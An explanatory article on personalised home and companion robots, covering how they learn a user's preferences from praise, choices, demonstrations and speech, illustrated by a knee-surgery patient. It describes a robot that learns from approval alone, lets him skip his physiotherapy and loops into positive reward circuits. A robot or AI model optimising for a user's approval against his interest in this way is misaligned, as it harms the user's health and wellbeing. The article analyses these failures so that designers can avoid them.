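# Robots that adapt to each user's approval: how personalisation works and what can go wrong

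## What a personalised robot is and what it learns from

A personalised robot changes how it speaks, moves and helps based on what it has learned about one person. Researchers have tried such robots mostly in teaching, therapy and the care of older people, and a few companies now sell them for the home. The robot learns from what the person tells it, from their habits, and from their approval, which means any sign, spoken or not, that they liked what it just did.

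For example, a robot might help a man who lives alone while he recovers from a knee operation. It prompts him to do his physiotherapy exercises, reads him the news and receives his visitors. Some mornings he doesn't feel like exercising. He grumbles when the robot insists, but when it lets him skip the exercises he praises it and stays friendly for the rest of the day. If the robot learns only from his approval, it will learn to let him skip them.

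### Customisation, adaptation and personalisation

People call a robot "personalised" for several different reasons. Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Personalisation*, a paper on the risks of robots that adjust to individuals, sort the cases by who starts the change, how it comes about, and how far and how long it reaches. Applied to the man's home, their definitions look like this:

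| | Who starts it | How it comes about | How long it lasts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customisation | The user | He chooses a setting | Until he changes the setting | He picks a slower voice and sets the exercise prompt for ten o'clock |
| Adaptation | The robot | It responds to its surroundings, or follows rules that suit people in general | For the moment, with no lasting record of him | It speaks louder while the kettle boils |
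| Personalisation | The robot | It infers something about him in particular | As long as it keeps and updates its record of him | It stops prompting at ten because he usually refuses then |

These can look identical to the man. If ten o'clock passes without a prompt, he may have switched the prompt off, the robot may have detected a visitor, or it may have inferred that he dislikes mornings. He knows about a setting he changed and can change it back, but he may not know that the robot has drawn a conclusion about him.

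That is an argument for customisation, but Andriella and colleagues point out that customising a robot takes effort and puts people at a disadvantage if they lack the time, skill or confidence to do it. Someone who can't find the settings menu, for example, is left with the factory settings. A robot that adapts on its own avoids this problem, but its rules often assume an average user, and the person using it may be different.

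The terms are meant to describe regions on a continuum, since one robot may do all of this within a single conversation. For example, a robot that asks "Shall I stop reminding you in the mornings?" has made an inference and then let the user decide.

Personalisation in this sense also takes time, so a robot that greets strangers at a conference can do little more than adapt. Longer contact deepens the robot's picture of a person, while a wider range of topics makes that picture broader but less dependable. The man's robot has both narrow and broad tasks. Exercise involves only a few relevant facts about him, while the news and the visitors reveal many more sides of his life, which the robot can more easily get wrong.

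### How praise becomes behaviour

The robot stores and updates a picture of the man, called its user model. Andriella and colleagues divide what such a model usually contains into preferences, profiles and habits. For this man, the model might record that he likes short prompts, that he is 78 with a weak right knee, and that he gets up at eight and refuses exercise before eleven. Some of these entries are guesses, which may be based on only two or three mornings.

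To act on a user model, the robot needs a policy, which is the rule it uses to choose what to do in a given situation. For example, the policy might be to prompt the user at ten o'clock if he is in his chair. The reward function is the rule that scores the outcome. To learn from reward, the robot tries actions and shifts its policy towards those that score well.

Suppose the designer gives the robot one point for praise, takes one away for a complaint and counts silence as zero. Over ten mornings of insisting, the man praises the robot twice, complains five times and says nothing three times, for a total of −3. Over ten mornings of letting him off, he praises it eight times and says nothing twice, for a total of +8. The robot learns to let him off, and the score takes no account of his knee.

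Now suppose the designer adds points for each completed session, and that the man completes six sessions in ten if the robot insists and none if it lets him off. At one point per session, insisting scores 3, which is still less than letting him off. At three points it scores 15, which is more. Insisting starts to score higher at a little under two points per session. Whoever picks that number decides how much annoyance to the man a session of exercise is worth, and the man will probably never be told.

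The user model and the reward function can fail separately, so a better user model does not fix a badly chosen reward. A robot with a poor user model is bad at predicting what will please the user. If the reward depends only on pleasing the user, a robot with an accurate model will identify exactly the mornings when the user most wants to be excused from a task.

### Approval, preference, reflective wish and interest

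The designer still has to decide what to reward, because "what the user wants" can mean several things, and in this man's case they differ.

The man's praise at ten o'clock is approval, a reaction to the last half-minute. A preference is a comparison between options, including ones the robot may never have offered. He praised the robot for skipping the session because the alternative was forty minutes of exercise on the floor. He would have chosen a ten-minute session after lunch with the radio on over skipping exercise altogether. A robot that takes his sincere praise to mean he would rather not exercise has therefore misread him.

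A reflective wish is what he would want after thinking it over, with the facts he has and without a sore knee influencing his decision. On Sunday evening, his daughter asks what he wants the robot for. He says he wants to be able to climb the stairs to his own bedroom by winter, and that the robot should keep urging him to exercise even when he is rude to it. On Tuesday morning, he would rather sit in the armchair than do any exercise. Both wishes are his own, and the robot can't follow one without going against the other.

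His interest is what is actually good for him, whether or not he sees it. Suppose the joint is inflamed this week and nobody knows. He has thought about it and decided to push on, but he ought to rest. If he gives in on Wednesday and praises the robot for letting him off, his approval happens to match his interest. Some philosophers define a person's good as whatever he would want with full information. On that view, his wish differs from his interest here only because he doesn't know about the inflammation. Others think some things are good for people regardless of what they would want. The designer has the same practical problem either way, because the user's smile doesn't show whether the joint is inflamed.

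The robot's other jobs raise the same problem. The man enjoys news about the failings of a party he dislikes, though he would say he wants to know what is going on in the country. He thanks the robot for turning away a neighbour by saying he is asleep, but by Friday he is lonely. The neighbour also had an interest in the visit, which the man's approval doesn't measure.

Intuition Robotics makes ElliQ, a tabletop companion robot for older people who live alone. *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026) examines the company's code of ethics, which states that its AI should "always act in the best interest of the user". The code also states that the user's wishes guide all interactions and should govern the robot's unprompted recommendations "when possible". These commitments conflict when a user wants to skip his exercises, and "when possible" doesn't settle which one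 takes priority.

Berlinger and colleagues report that the company's working answer is to have ElliQ and the user negotiate wellness goals. A caregiver can suggest a goal, but the user must agree before ElliQ promotes it. If the user connects the robot to health professionals, the professionals set some goals themselves, such as medication instructions. Because the user agrees to a goal in advance, what they wanted on Sunday evening counts. But ElliQ also learns what the user would prefer not to do and adjusts its recommendations, so what they want on Tuesday morning counts too. Two of the paper's seven authors work for Intuition Robotics, one as its chief executive, and the paper studies documents. It is therefore evidence of what the developers intend, but it can't show how ElliQ behaves in people's homes.

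That chief executive, Dor Skuler, describes a case in AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health*. A user repeatedly told ElliQ that she felt unwell. The robot asked her permission to tell her contact person, and she went to hospital, where doctors treated her for a urinary infection that had turned into sepsis. Skuler stresses that the robot does nothing without permission. Once asked, this user wanted what was in her interest. It would be harder to decide what the robot should do if a user who was just as ill refused.

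The robot should not simply pursue the man's interest and ignore his grumbling. Andriella and colleagues warn about robots in rehabilitation, education and dementia care that infer what serves a person's long-term well-being and put it ahead of what he says he wants. Even if each override is meant to help, after enough of them the person may come to expect the robot to decide. The robot could also be wrong about his interest, and his complaint may be the only sign of the error.

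### The feedback loop

Andriella and colleagues describe the robot's side of the process in layers: what it observes, what it infers, and what it changes about its behaviour. With the person included, the process is a loop:

signal → user model → behaviour → the person's response → new signal

The robot can learn from more than praise. The paper includes explicit feedback, such as an instruction or a correction, and behaviour, from a passing smile to a routine of many months. It also includes measures of the task, which for this man would include how many sessions he finishes, and traits that change slowly or not at all, such as his first language or cultural background. Many of these signals are hard to interpret. Hesitation can mean reluctance or poor hearing, and a smile may have nothing to do with the robot if the man's daughter has just phoned.

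On Monday the man praises the robot after a skipped session, and the robot records that he dislikes morning exercise. On Tuesday it doesn't prompt him. He is pleasant at breakfast, and the robot counts this in favour of its guess. By the weekend the guess looks well supported, but since Monday the robot has gathered no evidence about what he would have done if prompted. After a month of this loop, the man himself has changed. His knee is stiffer, the exercises hurt more, and he is more grateful to be let off.

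So the robot's behaviour determines which responses it observes and also changes the person who gives them. Andriella and colleagues make the closely related argument that people adjust to how a robot treats them, and their adjusted behaviour then confirms the robot's model of them. They add that the robot's internal measures will show this as success, since its predictions are accurate and its confidence rises. Catching the error requires either an outside check or exploration, in which the robot occasionally tries a morning prompt even though, according to its model, it shouldn't.

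The paper draws on earlier research and on workshop debates among experts. Its case for the loop in home robots is a well-motivated argument that has not been tested by measurements in a household, but it points to the same mechanism in recommender systems, the software that selects films or posts for a user. Its authors also suspect that robotics researchers look for benefits more readily than for risks, which would make evidence of this kind of harm scarce even if the harm were common.

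The same loop can help him. If the robot learns to prompt him ten minutes after lunch, he does the exercises, his knee loosens, and the next prompt is easier to accept. A robot can also respond without words, by coming closer, turning towards him or waiting, and its physical presence may add to its influence.

### Home and companion robots in 2026

Several robots that companies sold or showed in 2026 supposedly learn about their owners. Most of the detail comes from the makers.

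ElliQ has the longest record of home use. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Forget Gen Z*, interviewed Anthony Niemiec, an 88-year-old in New York State who has lived with one for about four years. The robot looks like a small lamp beside a touch screen and costs at least $40 a month, plus a $250 initiation fee. A company executive told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it speaks up unprompted, suggests stretching and reminds people to take their medication, and that users can ask it to forget details. Niemiec likes that it remembers things about him, but he sometimes has to tell it to leave him alone for a while. His account supports the claim that ElliQ keeps some record of its owner, but doesn't show whether it interrupts him less after he has sent it away. In January, Oitzman and Demaitre (2026), in *Negotiating independence*, reported new features for tracking goals and health care plans, which bring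 ElliQ closer to the physiotherapy example.

Enabot sells the EBO Max, a roaming robot with large animated eyes. According to Enabot, it recognises family members, learns their routines and preferences, and "Gets Smarter Over Time". The small print limits it to ten face profiles and one voice ID, which matters in a shared home because the robot needs to know who praised it to tell whose preference it has learned. Fatmi (2026), in *EBO Max review*, agreed that it learns more the longer one uses it. The Irish Times' *Enabot Ebo Max review* (2026) warned that its usefulness depends on how much data the owner will share, and that it occasionally gets lost. After living with one, the reviewer in the Irish Examiner's *Enabot EBO Max review* was unsure that it was essential beyond its novelty.

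Other claims concern machines that few people, if any, have lived with:

- **The Familiar** is a furry robot whose makers showed a prototype in May and expect to sell it in 2027. Its co-founder Ira Renfrew told Banino (2026), in *The AI experts behind this adorable robot*, that it will notice when someone has been inactive for a long time and invite him to get up. Renfrew wants to judge it by whether owners end up more connected to their lives, and not by how long they spend with it. That is a standard of interest, and much harder to measure than approval.
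- **The Uworld U1** is a line of humanoids from the Chinese company UBTech. Mehrotra (2026), in *China's UBTech unveils eerily lifelike companion robots*, reported that the company means them to learn routines and recognise emotions. UBTech also envisions versions with a chosen person's face and voice, which would be customisation.
- **NEO** is a humanoid for household chores. 1X, its maker, priced it at $20,000 or $499 a month and planned the first US deliveries for 2026. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, reported that human operators would control it at first, and Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, cautioned that it still needed reliable autonomy for everyday chores. If an operator guides the arms, an owner who praises a neatly folded towel is partly praising the operator.

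The closest match to the man with the bad knee comes from a university pilot. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026), by the Associated Press reporter Matt O'Brien, describes a wheeled robot called Stretch 4 in a New Hampshire apartment. It rolls into the living room and asks Brian Marquis, who has a brain injury and dementia, whether he wants to exercise now, yes or no. He says yes, and its screen plays a workout video. This help is useful, but a robot could provide it with just a timetable and a yes-or-no question, without a user model. To see whether a robot has personalised its behaviour, a reporter would have to watch it on the first day and again some months later, or watch the same model of robot with two different owners.

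## How a robot learns one person's preferences from feedback

A robot that adapts to its owner over months learns from what the owner says, does, or both. Stated preferences are those a person reports in an instruction, an answer or a rating, while revealed preferences are those an observer infers from behaviour, such as which of two routes someone picks.

The man recovering from a knee operation showed a different preference by his behaviour on Tuesday morning from the one he had stated on Sunday evening. Economists often trust what people do over what they say, because people give up nothing by stating a preference. But behaviour shows only how someone ranks the available options.

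Several signals carry this evidence. In the man's home they might look like this:

| Signal | What the robot records | What it infers | How the inference fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise or a rating | +1, half a second after it cancels the session | He approves of cancelling | He was thanking it for the news it had just read |
| A choice between two behaviours | He picks the slow, quiet route over the fast, noisy one | Quiet matters more to him than speed | The quiet route also stayed clear of his bad knee |
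| A physical correction or demonstration | The path of its arm after he pushes it aside | Cups should stay away from the laptop | He pushed only as far as his shoulder allowed |
| A spoken instruction | The words "not so early" | It should prompt him later | He meant the radio |
| An unspoken reaction | He turns away while it talks | The topic bores him | The sun was in his eyes |

### Praise and criticism

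In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from a reward. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (Akalin and Loutfi, 2021) surveys its use in physical robots that interact with people, and groups the studies by where the reward comes from. In most of them, it comes from a person's feedback. In others, it depends on how well the robot or its user performs a task, or on how well the robot keeps a set of internal variables, comparable to needs, at a healthy level.

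The best-known method of this sort is TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced it and tried it on simulated tasks such as the game Tetris. In 2013 Knox, Stone and Breazeal, in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, put it on a wheeled robot called Nexi. The trainer held a presentation remote on which one button meant +1 and another −1. Nexi sensed the distance and angle to an object that the trainer moved around, and could turn left, turn right, go forward or stay still. The program works in three steps:

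1. It works out what the trainer was reacting to. People press late, so it assumes that a press refers to something that happened between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds earlier, and spreads the score over the actions in that window.
2. It predicts approval. To estimate what the trainer would think of an action now, it averages the scores that the same action earned in the most similar past situations.
3. It takes the action with the highest predicted approval, and ignores whatever that action leads to later.

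Suppose the man's robot worked this way. It is ten o'clock and he is in his armchair. On the three most similar mornings when the robot prompted him, he gave −1, −1 and +1, an average of −0.33. On the three most similar mornings when it let him off, he gave +1, +1 and 0, an average of +0.67. So it lets him off. (Nexi's version also shrank each score according to how little the old situation resembled the new one.)

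Knox and colleagues taught Nexi five behaviours by changing only the feedback and how the trainer moved the object. In one, Nexi stopped about two feet from the object, as people do in conversation. In another, it swung from side to side, as if in a tantrum, whenever someone took the object away. The first behaviour took 27 minutes of active training, and the others took between five and ten. Knox was the only trainer, and he had more practice and a better strategy by the time he taught the later ones. A novice would probably need longer. Most of the failed sessions went wrong because the cameras lost sight of the object. Nexi kept acting on the object's last known position, while Knox, who didn't know this, judged its behaviour by where the object actually was. An audible alarm solved the problem.

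TAMER can ignore an action's long-term effects because its design assumes that the trainer has already weighed them, and that pressing +1 means the trainer found them good. That is reasonable when a researcher is teaching a robot to keep its distance. But the man in the armchair says "thank you" because he is relieved, not to teach the robot, and TAMER would treat his thanks as a judgement on all the effects of skipping the session, including those on his knee.

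Looking further ahead would not fix this if praise were still the only reward, because the robot would look ahead to more praise. It could also get stuck. If the man says "good" at every step towards the kitchen and never says "bad" when the robot wanders off, it can collect more praise by going in circles than by arriving. Researchers call this a positive reward circuit, and it is a real danger because people give more praise than criticism. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (Eggers, Dai and Gombolay, 2025) cites an earlier Tetris experiment in which 17 per cent of trainers kept rewarding a program that played terribly.

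In one pilot study, 14 people judged recorded attempts by a robot to move a soft toy. Half of the attempts clearly failed, yet the average ratio of positive to negative presses was 1.71 when the robot had a plain face and 2.65 when it had large eyes set low in the face, like a baby's. The difference between the faces could be chance (p = 0.061), and the sample was small. If the difference is real, it matters for home robots, because makers like to give them large eyes.

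TAMER also assumes that a person's opinion of an action doesn't depend on how the learner behaved before. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this with a virtual dog in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). They told each person that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at walking to a goal without crossing some green squares, and the dog behaved accordingly for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the same safe but roundabout route. People judged its first step by whether the dog was improving. On a scale from −50 to +50, those whose dog had been bad gave the step an average of +10, while those with an alright dog gave it −18 and those with a good dog −11.

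This kind of feedback resembles the *advantage* of an action, which is its value minus the average value of what the learner currently does. Suppose a prompt after lunch is worth 10 to the man and a morning prompt is worth 0. While the robot picks each half the time, the average is 5, so a lunch prompt gets 5 points of praise. Once it picks lunch nine times in ten, the average is 9 and the praise shrinks to 1. When it always picks lunch, he says nothing. A program that includes those silences in its average as zeros will lower its estimate of how much he likes lunch prompts, and may unlearn the behaviour he liked.

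MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm called COACH that avoids this. It uses each piece of feedback to make the preceding action more or less likely, and doesn't change the robot's policy when there is no feedback. They used it to train five behaviours on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. Other researchers extended TAMER by replacing the averaging with a neural network, and called the result Deep TAMER. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) reports that Deep TAMER could outperform its trainers at the task they were teaching.

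A robot gets few trials in a home, whichever algorithm it uses. If it prompts the user once a day and tries something other than its current best option one day in ten, it runs about three experiments a month. Akalin and Loutfi point out that long training tires users and wears out the hardware, so researchers often train in simulation first. But that requires a simulated person who reacts like a real one, which is hard to build.

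### A choice between two behaviours

Instead of waiting for praise, a robot can show two ways of doing something and ask which the person prefers. Most systems of this kind use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of options A and B for this person. If they are equal, he picks A half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, he picks A 73 per cent of the time, and if it is higher by 3, 95 per cent. So under this formula he sometimes picks the option with the lower reward, and he does so more often when the rewards are close.

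The robot runs the formula backwards, from choices to rewards. Suppose it brings the man his tea by a slow, quiet route (A) or a fast, noisy one (B), and that it considers two hypotheses. "Likes quiet" predicts a reward difference of +1, and "likes speed" predicts −1. Each starts at 50 per cent. He picks A. That choice had a probability of 0.73 if he likes quiet and 0.27 if he likes speed. The robot multiplies each hypothesis by the probability it gave to the choice, then rescales so that the two add up to 1:

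0.5 × 0.73 / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.73

It repeats the step after every answer:

| Times he has picked A in a row | Likes quiet | Likes speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% |

Each choice of A multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and each choice of B divides them by the same amount. If he picks B the fourth time, the robot's estimate falls back to 88 per cent.

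The 95 per cent figure is less reliable than it looks because the robot compares only the hypotheses that the designer supplied. If the man picks A because it passes on the side of his good knee, neither hypothesis explains his choice, but the robot will still reach 95 per cent confidence in one of them. The figure also depends on the size of the reward difference, which the designer chose. With ±3 in place of ±1, a single choice would take the robot from 50 to 95 per cent.

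A working system has far more than two hypotheses. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that carries coffee across a cluttered table. To score a path, the robot multiplies each feature, such as the path's length or how often the cup passes over fruit or over electronics, by a weight and adds the results. The weights represent the person's preferences. The robot keeps a large sample of possible sets of weights and updates its belief in them after every answer, as in the table above.

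CRED also chooses its questions. The robot learns nothing from a comparison of two paths if every plausible set of weights ranks them in the same order. CRED therefore picks a few very different sets of weights, plans the best path for each, and asks the user to compare the two paths that should reduce its uncertainty most. It can also rearrange the objects in an imagined scene, because some layouts don't require a trade-off. If a laptop is in the far corner of the table, for example, the user never has to choose between a short path and a safe one.

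In a study with 25 people, who answered six questions per task, the rewards that CRED learned had a median correlation with the correct ones of 0.97 for the coffee task and 0.78 for a delivery task with different road surfaces. The better of two rival methods reached 0.75 and 0.57, though the difference on the coffee task wasn't statistically significant. To have correct rewards to check against, Tung and colleagues told the participants what to prefer, for example to keep the cup away from electronics. The study therefore doesn't show that six questions are enough for someone with their own preferences, who may not have made up their mind.

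Answering questions also takes effort. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) asked ten adults with partial or complete paralysis to watch videos of a Stretch 3, a robot that fetches and carries, and to compare ways it might behave in a kitchen. Covering every pair would have taken 153 comparisons, but the participants had completed about 41 when the researchers stopped them at thirty minutes. This method was more demanding than CRED, which selects the useful pairs instead of asking about all of them. Even so, at 44 seconds a question, twenty well-chosen questions would take about a quarter of an hour. Each comparison also provides little information. A person has to watch two behaviours to supply at most one bit, as *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024) points out.

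Some preferences don't fit a sum of weights. Shankar and colleagues describe a user who prefers a fast robot to a slow one and a silent robot to a talkative one, but strongly dislikes a fast, silent robot because it startles her. If speed and silence each add a point, the fast, silent robot gets the highest score. To prevent this, the designer would have to think of the combination beforehand and give it its own weight.

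Pairwise comparison can also help during the cold start, when the robot has a new user. Maroto-Gómez, Castro-González and colleagues (2022), in *An adaptive decision-making system supported on user preference predictions*, surveyed 473 people about their background, habits and interests, and about which activities offered by a social robot called Mini they would enjoy. For each pair of activities, a model learned which one a given sort of person tends to prefer, and combining these results produced a ranking. Mini can then make suggestions as soon as a new user has answered a few background questions, and it mixes likely favourites with other activities to keep exploring. Participants found its suggestions more appropriate than random ones, but random suggestions are a weak baseline. A comparison with the most popular activity overall would have shown how much personalisation adds.

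### Demonstrations and corrections

A person who guides the robot's arm along a path tells it more than a choice between two options would, because he has passed over every other path he could have taken. Inverse reinforcement learning uses this. It looks for the reward function under which the person's behaviour would make sense:

1. The designer lists the features that might matter, such as the distance to the laptop or the length of the path.
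2. The robot records the path that the person demonstrates.
3. For each possible set of weights, it calculates how likely someone with those preferences would have been to take this path. The usual assumption is that the probability rises exponentially with the reward.
4. It shifts its belief towards the weights that made the path likely.

Suppose the robot can take three routes to bring the man his tea. If he cares about the laptop, their rewards are 2, 1 and 0. If he is in a hurry, they are 0, 1 and 2. He demonstrates the first route, which stays furthest from the laptop. The exponentials of 2, 1 and 0 are 7.4, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 11.1. The probability of his demonstration is therefore 7.4/11.1, or 67 per cent, if he cares about the laptop, and 1/11.1, or 9 per cent, if he is in a hurry. If both explanations were equally likely beforehand, the probability that he cares about the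 laptop is now 88 per cent. Reaching that figure took two choices in the earlier example.

The robot can also use a physical correction in the same calculation. When he pushes the arm outwards, the robot treats the resulting path as better than the one it had planned.

People can't attend to everything at once when they teach a robot. Someone showing it how to carry coffee may take care to avoid the laptop but forget to keep the mug away from the person sitting nearby. The robot may then conclude that hot coffee near that person's face is acceptable. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a system meant to correct such mistakes without another demonstration. It uses the variation in the demonstrations to tell which features the teacher controlled carefully and which he neglected, while a language model filters out features irrelevant to the task, such as the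 distance to an apple. The robot keeps what it learned about the carefully controlled features and discards what it learned about the neglected ones. It then asks pairwise questions about the neglected features, telling the person what it is unsure of and what to look at.

In simulation, this method beat the standard way of choosing questions by up to 30.8 per cent when the robot could ask only a few. In a study with users, the better-aimed questions and the explanations each improved the result, and each made the other more effective. With explanations, however, the robot also assumes that users consider only what it asks them to concentrate on. If it asks a user to concentrate on the distance to the person and he rejects a path because the mug was tilting, the robot will draw the wrong conclusion about distance.

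A robot must also decide what to keep from a correction once the scene changes. In *Pack It My Way* (Kotapati, Gao and Lin, 2026), a robot arm put an object into a container next to two other objects. Twelve people from a university then corrected the robot, either by speaking to a program or by guiding a human expert who steered the arm remotely. The robot stored each correction as a direction and distance relative to the other objects. The experimenters then moved those objects and let the robot try again on its own.

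After the objects were moved, quality didn't change significantly for protection, where a soft object had to shield a fragile one from a heavy one. It rose for tight or loose packing, which Kotapati and colleagues attributed to the new layout, since the robot had learned nothing further. For grouping, quality fell after spoken corrections. The robot had stored "Group it with Object 2" as a fixed distance and direction from Object 2, without the reason for it, so in the new layout that position could be closer to the wrong object.

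### Spoken instructions

The speech program in that experiment only matched keywords, and participants had a card listing the phrases it accepted. In other systems from 2026, a language model interprets what people say, and a smaller, more predictable program stores the result and moves the robot.

Shankar and colleagues built a system that turns comments into rules for the robot, for the same ten people with paralysis. A participant watches the robot and comments freely, for example "that scared me, it's too fast!" A language model reads the comment together with the person's medical background and the stage of the task, so that the robot doesn't simply become slow everywhere. The model sorts the comment using a framework that occupational therapists use to describe patients' needs, then writes down a default setting, any exceptions and the reason for each. For one user with a stroke, the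 robot was to keep a medium distance in general and a larger one when approaching from the side, because the user had felt uncomfortable there. The model turns these rules into a tree of yes-or-no questions. It repeats the whole process ten times, and a second language model picks the tree with the fewest structural faults.

Participants took 6 minutes 16 seconds on average to comment, using between 4 and 226 words. Three occupational therapists judged that the resulting rules were safe and matched what people had asked for. But a questionnaire took only 4 minutes 10 seconds and was also easy for participants. For the three settings studied (speed, distance and how often the robot announces what it is doing), a form may do just as well. Shankar and colleagues argue that someone has to write a new form for every new ability, whereas people can comment on anything. The researchers didn't compare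 how the robot behaved under each method. The therapists also noticed that the rules stay the same until the person comments again, so a user who wants constant announcements in the first week will still get them when she no longer needs them.

Speech is less suited to fine adjustments, such as how hard to press. Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues (2026), in *TacStyle*, deal with this by separating the task, which is what the robot should do, from the style, which is how it should do it. Folding a shirt is a task, and folding it loosely or tightly is a style. The system learns styles as follows:

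1. People record the task in several styles. There were 30 simulated demonstrations of wiping a table, at five levels of pressure, and 15 real ones of a robot arm folding a T-shirt together with a human partner, at three levels of tightness.
2. One neural network compresses each demonstration into a single number, the style value. Another learns to reproduce the movement from that number and from what the robot's sensors register.
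3. During training, the system penalises style values whose distance from each other is out of proportion to the difference between the movements. Halfway along the scale should therefore mean roughly halfway between the two extremes.
4. The researchers label only the two ends, for instance "gentle" and "firm". When a request comes in, a language model reads it along with the current style value and picks a new one.

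The language model has instructions to move the value by 10 to 20 per cent of the range for "slightly more" and by 30 to 40 per cent for "much more". On a firmness scale from 0 to 1, a robot wiping at 0.5 moves to between 0.6 and 0.7 when the user says "a bit more firmly".

TacStyle came closest to the requested style in both tasks. Another system, which fed the words directly into the robot's policy, did about as well when it had labels for every style in the training data, but did worst when it had labels for only the two extremes. When asked five times in a row to fold "a bit more loosely than before", TacStyle loosened the fold step by step, while the other system settled on one tightness.

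A second language model wrote all of these requests, and they are probably clearer than those of a real user busy with laundry. The system also handles only one dimension of style, so it can't follow a request like "firmly but slowly". It treats "a bit" as the same amount for every user. A user who says "a bit gentler" is setting the robot's behaviour himself, which is customisation. To personalise, the robot would have to remember his usual setting from day to day and learn how much he tends to mean by "a bit".

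### Smiles, attention and withdrawal

People give unspoken reactions without effort, and the robot can collect them all day. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explored whether a TAMER program could learn from its trainer's facial expressions. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) decodes brain signals into a reward. A simulated robot arm trained with this reward to move objects around obstacles did about as well as one trained with a detailed reward that engineers had written by hand.

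A robot can also learn from a person's ordinary activity. *PARAssist* (2026) describes an earlier robot that watched a person do their share of a joint task, such as making a pizza. It inferred the order in which they liked to work and how many items they wanted in the shared space, and combined this with what they told it by pressing buttons.

Robots used in therapy and teaching often learn from the user's engagement, which a program estimates from camera images. Stolarz, Mitrevski and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-based personalisation of robot behaviour for robot-assisted therapy*, used this signal with QTrobot, a small robot that plays a memory game. The robot reads out a list of three, five or seven emotions, and the player taps the matching pictures in the right order. The robot then chooses the length of the next list and whether to encourage or challenge the player. Its reward combines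 the player's score with the estimated engagement, and the weight given to engagement affects which actions it learns to choose.

To save players time, Stolarz and colleagues grouped earlier players by performance and engagement, built a simulated player for each group and let the robot practise on those. In another version, a supervisor could correct the robot's choice before it acted. Six adults then played with the real robot. The supervised version seemed to work best for both engagement and score, but the researchers say a larger study is needed to confirm this. They designed the system with autistic children in mind, and these children may show interest differently from the six adults.

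When a camera image is ambiguous, a supervisor or a direct question can clarify how the user feels. A project at the University of Southampton combines explicit feedback with facial expression, posture and speech, and focuses on detecting when a user becomes frustrated. The researchers have tested it with two robots, TIAGo and Pepper, in tasks that include handling objects together and conversation. Combining signals helps when they fail for different reasons. For example, a user who turns his face away from the sun may look uninterested, but his voice will still sound interested.

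Withdrawal is harder for a robot to learn from than a frown, because a user who goes to another room gives one negative signal and then no more. A robot that updates on every reaction will therefore get most of its feedback from people who tolerate it, and at times when they feel sociable.

### What the feedback leaves out

**Delayed effects.** Nexi's program looked back less than a second for the cause of a button press. People who compare two paths for a cup can't judge what effects they will have next week. If the man's knee stiffens over a month of skipped sessions, the robot gets no button press that it could trace back to them. A designer can also reward the robot for a measured result, such as the number of stairs he climbs, but the man's feedback doesn't show how much weight that result should get. These methods also generally treat his preference as fixed while the robot learns it,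 although the robot may be changing it.

Eggers and colleagues report that many of the people who judged the robot with the soft toy encouraged it or said that it was "trying his best". The program would have recorded this praise for effort as success. Comparisons remove part of this problem. If the man is so polite that he adds a point to everything the robot does, the scores for both options, r_A and r_B, go up by one and the difference stays the same. For the same reason, the robot can't learn from comparisons alone that he dislikes both options.

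**Fatigue.** People give less feedback as training goes on. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that this could be because people are satisfied, as the advantage calculation suggests, or because they are tired of giving feedback. Tiredness from giving one kind of feedback can also affect how people rate the next. In the study with paralysed users, one participant went straight from the long series of comparisons to the spoken comments, and reported far more effort and frustration with the comments than the others did. From those ratings alone, a robot would have learned that this person dislikes talking to it.

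A robot can mistake a person's reaction to something else for feedback on its own behaviour. For example, a man swears because his knee hurts as he reaches for his tea. A physiotherapist in the room would ask about the knee, but the robot has just put the cup down, so it lowers its score for the way it serves tea.

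## How a robot remembers a person, and what that improves

At breakfast on Monday, the man with the bad knee snaps at his robot, "Ask me after lunch, when my knee has loosened up. And bring my tea in my own cup." To behave differently on Thursday, the robot has to store something from this remark and retrieve it at the right moment. How much it retains depends on whether it keeps its user model as numbers, written notes or pictures.

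### A profile made of numbers

Recommender systems predict how a user would rate each film or post. *Reimagining Social Robots as Recommender Systems* (Huang, Doğan and Gunes, 2026) proposes building social robots the same way, with the robot's possible next actions in place of films or posts. A recommender starts from a table of ratings, with a row for each user and a column for each item. Most users have rated only a few items, so the program has to fill in most of the table. The most common method, collaborative filtering, does this using the ratings of people with similar tastes.

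The program gives the man a short list of numbers, and gives every action a list of the same length. To predict his reaction to an action, it multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. Suppose there are only two numbers, which happen to track a liking for quiet and a liking for effort, and that his are 0.9 and −0.4:

| Action | Its numbers | Predicted reaction |
|---|---|---|
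| Read him the news | 0.8 and 0.0 | 0.72 |
| Ten minutes of stretching with the radio on | 0.6 and 0.3 | 0.42 |
| A full exercise session | 0.1 and 0.9 | −0.27 |

The robot reads him the news, compares his reaction with the prediction, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. A working system would use many more numbers and learn them itself, so nobody could easily tell the man what any one of them means.

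The program can respond to Monday's remark by lowering its prediction for morning prompts and raising it for prompts after lunch, but it cannot record the reason. When the knee heals, the profile will stay the same until his reactions change. Huang and colleagues would add a second profile that follows his recent behaviour more closely. They would also label each action with its setting and purpose, so that the program can treat a prompt at breakfast differently from the same prompt after lunch.

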